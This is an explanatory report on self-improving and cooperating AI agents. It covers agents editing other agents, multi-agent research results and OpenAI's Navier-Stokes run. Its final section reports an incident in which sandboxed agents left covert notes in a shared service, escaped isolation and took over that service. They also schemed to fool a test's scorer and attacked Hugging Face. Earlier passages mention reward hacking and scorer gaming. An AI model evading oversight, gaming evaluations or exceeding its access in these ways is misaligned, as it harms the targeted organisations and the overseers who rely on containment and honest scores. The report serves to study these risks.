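B has the best score but is less likely to be drawn than C or D, because it has already had two chances to produce something better. Suppose C is drawn. Its meta agent reads the archive and past results and finds that C approves almost every claim. It then edits a copy of C so that the task agent must check the sailing date before approving a claim, and the meta agent must log each change and its effect on the score.

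The result is agent E. It gets at least one of 10 trial claims right, so it is tested on the full set, where it scores 0.55. E joins the archive, m rises to 0.55, and C now has one offspring. C's chance of being picked in the next draw falls from 49 to 17 per cent, while E's is 46 per cent. If E is picked, its own meta agent will edit the code, with the log that C's meta agent lacked. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, E could have inherited better tools, but the prompt that directs the search for improvements would have stayed the same.

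### What the hyperagents gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of work. For coding, they used Polyglot again. In paper review, agents predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on getting the robot to walk forward, and the final test was to get it to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The researchers held back the fourth kind, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, to see whether skill at improving agents would carry over.

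On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the older system, with their score rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The differences were larger in paper review and robotics. The search results in this table are medians of five runs of 100 rounds each, measured on tasks not used in the search.

| System | Paper review (share correct) | Robot rewards (task score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
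| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The improvement in paper review was smaller than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and an agent that accepts nearly every paper is right about half the time. A fairer comparison is with the reviewer that people wrote, which scored 0.630, or with the version of the older system that people adapted by hand. Hyperagents had higher medians than the adapted version on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. They clearly saved people the work of adapting the system to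 each new task.

The mathematics test is better evidence that the agents had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and gave each meta agent 50 attempts to produce a good grader. They froze the meta agent so that it could not improve during the test, and measured how much higher the best new agent scored than the starting agent.

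The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, while the experienced hyperagents achieved 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. So nearly all the benefit came from the part that edits agents, though none of these meta agents had worked on mathematics before. Part of the gain again came from getting the answer format right, but the original meta agent also had 50 attempts and mostly failed to do even that.

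The experienced hyperagents' advantage was mainly speed. Inexperienced ones that modified their own meta agents for 200 rounds reached 0.610 on mathematics grading, which was not significantly lower than the experienced ones' 0.640.

The meta agents had added tools that a human engineer would recognise, including records of which changes had raised or lowered the score and notes for later generations. In one note, a meta agent wrote that an agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers and judging only 52 per cent correctly, and attributed this to an earlier change that had over-corrected. A later agent could use the warning to avoid repeating the mistake. In terms of the five channels, edits to the scaffold had created a shared memory.

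Other systems share more widely. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search that can compare how agents from different lines of descent handled the same task before it edits one of them, and reports that this adds no test runs. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a group of agents evolves together and its members reuse one another's improvements. Better agents guided the repair of faulty ones, and the group recovered from bugs in fewer rounds than agents evolving alone. This is direct evidence that corrections can spread between agents, but a coding benchmark would not show whether unsafe habits had spread with them.

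### What the agents could not edit

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people drew a line between what the agents could change and what they could not:

| Agents could edit | Stayed fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts of the task agent and the meta agent | The underlying model |
| Tools, memory and logs | The evaluation and its tasks |
| Error handling and the reading of answers | The rule for choosing parents |
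| The order of steps and the number of calls to the model | The number of rounds and the time limit for each |

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for not letting agents change the parts in the fixed column: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping the runs comparable. These fixed parts are easy to overlook when someone describes a system as rewriting itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of such systems, cautions that a system with an editable meta agent does not necessarily have an editable evaluation or acceptance rule. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that researchers need to record which component changes and which evaluation stays fixed.

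Both sides of the argument over autonomous agents can cite these results. Agents achieved real gains by making lasting changes to agents without a person approving each one, which supports people who see such systems as a tool. But we know the gains are real because they were measured by a test that the agents could not change. In the side experiment, where agents could reach the evidence behind a test, one got full marks for a fault it had not fixed. The experiments therefore support letting agents edit a great deal within limits that people control. They are weak evidence about what would happen without those limits.

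Gaming is still possible with a fixed test. Hyperagents never saw the final test tasks, but they could see their results on the training tasks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might exploit weaknesses in those tasks. They also warn that the system will copy any biases in its benchmark. For example, an agent that learns to predict past conference decisions will reproduce the reviewers' prejudices.

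As precautions, the researchers ran the agents in sealed environments with no general internet access, limited their time and computing resources, and logged every change. They write that these safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable, because they could change faster than people can audit them. The earlier paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine said that small misalignments could grow over generations if the benchmark did not measure them. It suggested keeping one part of the system unmodifiable and able to evaluate and halt the rest.

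Zhang and colleagues state that their results in *Hyperagents* "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and the test stayed the same. Robots that ran on language models levelled off even sooner in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), where improvement stopped after one or two accepted changes. A later experiment in that paper also let the system rewrite its method of improvement, but again kept the evaluator and the final test out of its reach.

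A plateau under a fixed test does not show that progress would also plateau under a changing one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let agents change more, including the evaluation, the environment in which they run and eventually the hardware. That might restart progress, but it would also give agents control over the parts that currently let people tell progress from gaming.

### Letting agents edit the selection rule

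In a first attempt, Zhang and colleagues started with purely random selection of parents and let the agents rewrite the selection rule. The agents soon replaced it with well-known strategies that balance good candidates against untried ones. Average test scores on paper review and robotics were 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the rule that people designed. The experiment shows that agents can write a reasonable selection rule, but none of the differences in scores was statistically significant, so it does not show that their rules are better than either alternative.

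In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that works on AI research tasks, such as training a model. The outer agent can change how the inner agent chooses which solutions to develop and which to submit, but not how the system chooses between inner agents. The system bases that choice on hidden data, and the inner agent sees only a separate public score.

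In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of a research agent that engineers had developed over two years. That same agent did the rewriting, so the eight-day result also relied on the engineers' two years of work. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for that. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate dropped from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. One plausible reason is that exploiting quirks of the public score did not improve an inner agent's hidden grade. This is encouraging for people who want to use agents to make agents safer, but 32 per cent is still far too high to leave the agents' results unchecked.

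The inner agents got better at research, but it is unclear whether they also got better at improving other agents. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the new agents in the outer role, it kept producing accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better improver than the human-built agent.

The AIDE² run produced only seven accepted rewrites in eight days, so an engineer could have read each one before it took effect without slowing the run much. The gains therefore probably did not require leaving people out. Human approval would cause much longer delays if thousands of agents changed one another every minute.

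### Letting agents edit the test

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also lets its evaluators evolve. The system is designed partly for work that has no ready-made test, such as writing scientific papers, since a program can't judge a paper's quality as easily as it can check whether code runs. It therefore evolves writers together with reviewers, or coders together with code reviewers.

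If the reviewer and the agents it judges could both change at any time, a rising score might only mean that the reviewer had become more lenient. To avoid this, the system divides the search into periods and keeps one reviewer fixed throughout each period to judge all the work. Meanwhile, challengers try to match decisions that people have already made, such as which papers a conference accepted. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never compares scores from different reviewers.

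Measurement error limits the comparison between reviewers. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of the true figure, the new reviewer's true accuracy can be at most 2η below the old one's. With errors of up to three percentage points, a replacement could be six points worse. The guarantee also applies only to work like the examples. A reviewer that agrees well with past decisions about human papers might still misjudge papers of a kind that no person has written.

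For coding, Iacob and colleagues used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and the model GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The unmodified model passed 68.8 per cent of the held-out tasks. A search with a fixed evaluation found a scaffold that raised this to 75.0 per cent, and a search with an evolving code reviewer found one that raised it to 82.1 per cent. This is the strongest result for letting agents change part of their own evaluation. The evolving reviewer was used alongside the benchmark's ordinary tests, which remained in place throughout as an outside check.

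In proof writing, the evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-built system. One of the three graders had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that grader's marks, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-built system 4.08.

The paper-writing results have a similar weakness. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from the evolved writer, compared with 21.8 per cent from a writer that evolved under a fixed reviewer. One panel member came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of the evolved writer's papers. But AI reviewers can be too generous to AI writing. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted.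 The resulting reviewer treated AI-written and human papers about equally. No human reviewer read any of the generated papers, so nobody yet knows whether they were better or were only more likely to be accepted by AI reviewers.

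## What have groups of cooperating agents solved?

The best-known result from a group of agents is a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which OpenAI published in September 2026. The solution included a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proof passed this check, which is a much stricter test than an AI reviewer's opinion. Since its correctness is not in doubt, the case is good for asking how much the agents did by themselves and whether they needed to cooperate.

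### The Navier-Stokes problem

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

In this equation, u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side is the sum of its causes. Engineers and scientists use the equations to design aircraft, forecast weather and study blood flow.

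The Navier-Stokes problem is whether the speed at some point in a fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. Mathematicians call this a singularity or blow-up. Viscosity smooths out differences in speed, so it might always prevent a singularity. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

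In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Versions A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Versions C and D state that it can break down even if the starting motion and the outside force are smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of C and D. In the paper's construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

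This resolves the prize problem but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it. Quanta Magazine explains that the result also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules, whereas the equations treat them as perfectly continuous. The result is therefore strong evidence that agents can solve major problems, but weak evidence that their solutions bring practical benefits.

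### The run, and where people steered it

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups, and each agent could message others in its group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

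The researchers also set some easier problems, including the same blow-up question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without the viscosity term. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even with no outside force. According to OpenAI, the result surprised the researchers and persuaded them that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target.

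The group that resolved Navier-Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Euler result took about 50 of those hours, so the concentrated effort on Navier-Stokes lasted at most about 38. GPT-6 Astra, an older and weaker model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

People intervened at several points along the way:

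| What people did | How it affected the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Chose the problems, including easier ones | Led to the Euler result |
| Gave different versions of the problem to different groups | Some groups tried to prove smoothness while others tried to prove breakdown |
| Moved agents from the other Millennium problems after the Euler result | Concentrated computing power on Navier-Stokes |
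| Gave those agents the Euler solution | Let them start from a related proof |
| Encouraged the groups to try different approaches | Made it less likely that all would follow the same false lead |
| Used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to merge the groups' most useful insights into new prompts | Carried discoveries between groups, including to the one that succeeded |
| Switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run | Changed the weights behind the agents |

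The agents therefore worked autonomously within a stage, while people decided what the next stage would be. Agents in the same group updated one another through messages. People made it possible for groups to share discoveries, although an agent merged the discoveries. OpenAI does not describe agents changing one another's scaffolds or weights.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) on Navier-Stokes alone. Some reports give larger totals of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens, which cover every problem that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's executives said solving Navier-Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.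 The Navier-Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price, but the new model's real running cost is unknown.

A person reading one message a second without a break would need 31 days to read the Navier-Stokes messages. Nobody had to read them to know that the proof was right, because Lean checked the steps. People only had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the one in the prize problem. But people can't tell from a valid proof what else the agents did. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolating the agents for that, and its announcement does not report what the monitoring found.

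### Whose ideas were they?

The rumour that prompted the run was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster announced that the two had proved blow-up for several related equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had worked for about a year with AI models from several companies, and according to Scientific American, the main advance came on 15 August.

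Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their direction and rushed to pursue it, and whether their private work in Codex had contributed. Axios also reports that he alleges Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make the discussions public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

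Bubeck denied that OpenAI had built on the pair's work. He told reporters that the company had not given its models the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour started its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force, and does not intend to claim the prize. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

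The accounts also differ on how similar the proofs are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, but that its Navier-Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI and the pair could both have drawn on published work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity alone does not show copying.

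Those two mathematicians had found a way to build a singularity, or blow-up, by combining an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. But the combined force was not smooth, so their solution did not meet the conditions of the prize. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams appear to have made the combined force smooth.

Whatever the truth about the data, the dispute weakens any claim that the full Navier-Stokes problem required 10,000 agents. Two mathematicians using commercially available models had already proved the Euler result with a force, and said they had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier-Stokes. They might well have solved the full problem without a large group of agents, although probably not in 88 hours.

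### When more agents make things worse

OpenAI has not reported what 10,000 agents would have achieved without communicating. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the result came from cooperation and how much from a better model and many attempts. Researchers have run such comparisons on smaller problems, and the results vary widely.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents never communicated, and a final step combined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised group, one agent directed the rest. In a decentralised group, all the agents discussed the task, and a hybrid group had both a director and some discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave each group the same total budget as the single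 agent.

| Task | One agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a group was −0.3 per cent, but this does not predict the effect on any one task. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another studies the news and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the item. A centralised group used its budget on coordination, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the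 inventory, which every agent could already see.

Groups tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less to gain and coordinating still took effort. The office tasks were a mild exception.

The study reports that errors grew 17.2 times in independent groups and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often tasks fail. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. The experiment used groups of at most four agents and models from 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about how 10,000 agents running on a much stronger model would perform.

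Even a comparison on equal budgets may favour the group, because one agent can make better use of its budget by answering the same question several times and submitting the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies. Groups had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with several independent attempts. Across 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or matched resources, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and scored no higher in 74 per cent of them.

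Most of the nine studies were sceptical tests of claims for groups, so they are not a fair sample of all research, though they include careful work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that need several linked facts, when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that software had designed automatically. A vote among five separate attempts usually did better than these groups, which cost up to ten times as much.

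Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task suited to groups, in which agents had to extract share prices from a long document, calculate several investors' profits and compare them. The automatically designed groups still lost to voting, but a group designed by experts did well. It had separate agents for finding and calculating, and ordinary code to coordinate them. So the failure of the automatic designs did not extend to all groups.

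### Why discussion needs a checker

Discussion can correct a mistaken agent, but it can also persuade an agent to drop a correct answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, a the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. After one round the share that is right becomes:

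p + (1 − p)a − pb

Over many rounds, the share of agents that are right moves towards a / (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, that is 60 per cent. Discussion then helps a group in which 40 per cent of the agents start out right, but if 70 per cent start out right, one round lowers the share to 65 per cent and further rounds bring it closer to 60 per cent.

Suppose the agents also have a checker that blocks 95 per cent of changes from a right answer to a wrong one and lets every correction through. Then b falls to 0.01, and the share moves towards 97 per cent. Discussion now helps the same agents unless nearly all of them were right at the start. The model assumes that a and b stay constant, whereas real agents may defer to a majority, but it shows why a reliable check can matter more than the number of agents.

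Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment showed what can happen without one. Five copies of a small model debated exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7 per cent right, about the same as a vote among separate attempts, but ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents that had not talked. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled much more often by the debate.

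Larger groups also have more to read. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as agents are added, while token use grows with the square of their number. In logical reasoning, one model's accuracy fell by 27 per cent between one agent and eight. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs. It can hardly have every agent read everything, so how it passes on and filters discoveries is likely to be important. OpenAI's account gives little detail about this.

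### When sharing discoveries helps

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested agents under conditions closer to those of the Navier-Stokes run. The agents were identical, had no assigned roles and shared a log of findings. On the main tasks, they could measure their progress. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result. The researchers compared each team's result with the best result from agents that worked separately.

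| Task | Separate agents | Cooperating agents | Best result before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle games, five agents (share solved) | 2.2% | 8.0% | not given |
| Packing irregular shapes into a rectangle (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Making a very small program that recognises handwritten digits (bytes) | 3,160 | 1,957 | 2,461 |

Park and colleagues used 64 solo attempts at each game to calculate how well separate agents would do. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, five attempts chosen at random have a 5 in 64 chance, or 7.8 per cent, of including it. By this measure, 33 separate agents would match the success rate of five cooperating ones. On one game, none of the 64 solo attempts succeeded, but teams of five solved it 65 per cent of the time.

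The cooperating teams' higher token use doesn't fully explain their success. They used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed almost four to five times the team's tokens to match its success rate. In another game, a single agent with five times the normal budget never finished, while teams of five finished in 15 per cent of attempts.

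In the packing task, the agents built on one another's work in three steps, none of which would have been enough alone. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description of this idea, but not the code, and wrote a faster version that could try every orientation of a piece. A third also counted contact with the walls of the box.

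There are good reasons not to generalise too far. Teams solved only four of the 25 games, and on seven they made less progress than separate agents. The digit-recognition result comes from a single team. Cooperation also failed when each agent's budget was too small. Five agents that split one agent's budget did worse than a single agent with all of it. On command-line tasks, where agents could not reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better, a pair of cooperating agents did no better than two separate attempts.

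Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, tracked how discoveries passed between agents through a shared memory. Four agents tried to speed up a program that initially took 147,734 processor steps. They cut this to 1,103, while a single agent in a separate run reached 1,350. About 36 per cent of the four agents' attempts started from another agent's code, and 17 per cent of these produced an improvement, compared with 9 per cent of all attempts. Two-thirds of the new records came from attempts that built on another agent's work. The four agents also beat the best of four separate runs on all three tasks where the researchers compared them. When the researchers stopped a single agent from keeping notes and skills, its result worsened from 1,350 steps to 1,601.

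Other recent experiments found less benefit from exchange. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), agents searched for formulas that fit scientific data. The largest gains came from spreading a fixed budget over more independent attempts, and it remained unclear whether sharing partial results helped. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that agents working separately can also find strong programs, but that they find them sooner when they share successful ideas. For Navier-Stokes, it is a plausible guess that cooperation saved a great deal of time, but it is less certain that the agents needed it to find a proof. The smaller Euler run supports this guess a little, since fewer than 100 agents solved a very hard problem.

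### Agents "in the wild"

The agents in these experiments all had the same operator. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead describes EinsteinArena, an open platform where different people's agents work on the same mathematical problems. Each problem has a public scoring program, a leaderboard and a discussion board. An agent can download the best solution so far and try to improve it. Between March and May 2026, agents on the platform set records on 11 problems.

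The clearest gain was on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12, but nobody knows the exact number in 11 dimensions. For about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 balls. Mathematicians then found one with 592, and an AI system called AlphaEvolve later found one with 593.

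To guide agents towards 594, the platform added up all the overlaps between balls, so that a score of zero meant a valid arrangement:

1. Several agents made small improvements to early arrangements, none of which was close to valid.
2. Another agent found a quite different arrangement with much less overlap.
3. An agent called KawaiiCorgi took this arrangement from the platform and used a better method of optimisation, which cut the remaining error to about 10⁻⁵⁰.
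4. The same agent noticed that certain values were very close to whole numbers. It made them exact, and the overlap disappeared.

The first new record came from an open exchange between agents. Bianchi and colleagues then directed agents to extend the arrangement, which raised the record to 604.

The scoring program needed repeated repairs. Its original arithmetic was not precise enough to tell a valid arrangement from one that was very slightly wrong, and Bianchi and colleagues eventually raised its precision to 80 digits. They also had to block other kinds of invalid solution. An outside check that agents cannot change can therefore still be wrong, and thousands of attempts to get a high score are likely to expose its errors.

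Not all 11 records were important. One improved a figure for packing circles from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Another research system has since beaten the platform's result on a different problem. The results also lack a comparison with agents that could not see one another's work. The history of the kissing number shows that agents used other agents' discoveries, but it doesn't show how long one good agent would have taken.

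Small groups of agents can produce new mathematics. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a team of three specialised agents: one manages a store of knowledge, one writes proofs in ordinary language and one writes them in Lean. The system solved ten open problems over two months, and people could give feedback along the way. The Lean agent gave the team the kind of checker that makes discussion safer.

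### Problems that no proof checker can settle

Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Agents can propose drugs that might kill cancer cells and criticise one another's proposals, but only experiments can show which proposals are right.

In Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents develops hypotheses for a research goal that a scientist sets in ordinary language (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). Some agents generate hypotheses, others review them, and further agents refine those that rank highest in a tournament of comparisons. The whole process relies on AI judgement, so the ranking could favour ideas that only sound good.

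The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and in laboratory tests some of them inhibited cancer cells at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and experiments on small clusters of human liver tissue supported some of them. These results justify further research but do not show that the treatments would work, because many drugs that kill cells in a dish fail in patients.

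A second group of agents designed 92 nanobodies, which are small proteins related to antibodies. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Swanson, Wu and colleagues, describes how agents with different specialities held meetings under an agent acting as lead scientist, while a human researcher gave general guidance. In the laboratory, two of the nanobodies bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19 and still bound strongly to the original form.

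The successful experiments in both cases do not show whether a single agent would have had the same ideas, a weakness they share with the Navier-Stokes run. Laboratory checks are also slower than those in mathematics, where a program can score a packing of shapes in seconds and agents can build on a discovery almost at once. If each check takes weeks in a laboratory, 10,000 agents can produce far more ideas than anybody can test, and people have to choose which to test.

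In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to correct ten alignment faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

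This is some of the best evidence that agents can help make AI safe. But each of the ten faults had a measure, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try another. The models were also small, and a method that makes a small model less deceptive may not work on one that can recognise when it is being tested.

Somebody then has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI models are much worse at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77 per cent for people. The model's advantage over guessing was only about nine pairs, so luck could explain much of it.

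When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). The experts' choices are an imperfect standard, since a proposal they like may produce nothing useful. Still, the models' poor results are a reason not to let agents set the direction of safety research on their own, even if they do much of the work. In the Navier-Stokes run, people made that kind of decision when they saw the Euler proof and moved the agents to a more promising problem.

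## What happened when isolated agents began to cooperate without permission?

Two months before the Navier-Stokes run, agents at OpenAI formed an unplanned group and chose its work themselves. OpenAI had given them separate tasks in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them from contacting one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

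Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from the agents' messages and records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

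### Notes in a shared service

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Agents often need ordinary software packages, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI that supplied those packages. Many agents used the same copy of Artifactory with the same login.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, but it left a file behind. Four days later, another agent lacked a file about proteins and left a note asking others to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own.

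By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a weakness in Artifactory, partly by using information in the notes. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. Heavy use by agents brought it down on 4 July.

OpenAI's security staff found the break-in, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and rebuilt Artifactory. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages for one another again.

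Rebuilding Artifactory cleared the agents' shared memory but did not change their weights. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July agents while the first message board existed, and later found that the training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The new agents therefore lacked the old messages but probably tended to look for somewhere to write new ones.

### A test that many agents could not pass

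ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. This data, called a flag, proves that the agent got in. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of its models. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

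The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks have no legitimate solution, meaning that an agent cannot get the flag through the specified weakness. Thirty per cent of the 898 tasks is about 270, but only 198 had never been solved. If the estimate is right, models must have solved some of the other 700 in a way the creators did not intend.

The agent that started the main message board had one of the impossible tasks. Late on 8 July, after concluding that it could not solve the task as intended, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the software, and another later confirmed that the method worked.

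The agents could have stopped there, since OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their joint effort over the next two days trying to fool this second check, which OpenAI had not installed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for whom this was the main motive. About 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents had only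 a vague expectation that Hugging Face would hold something useful.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that made a Hugging Face server release private data. At that point, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90 per cent.

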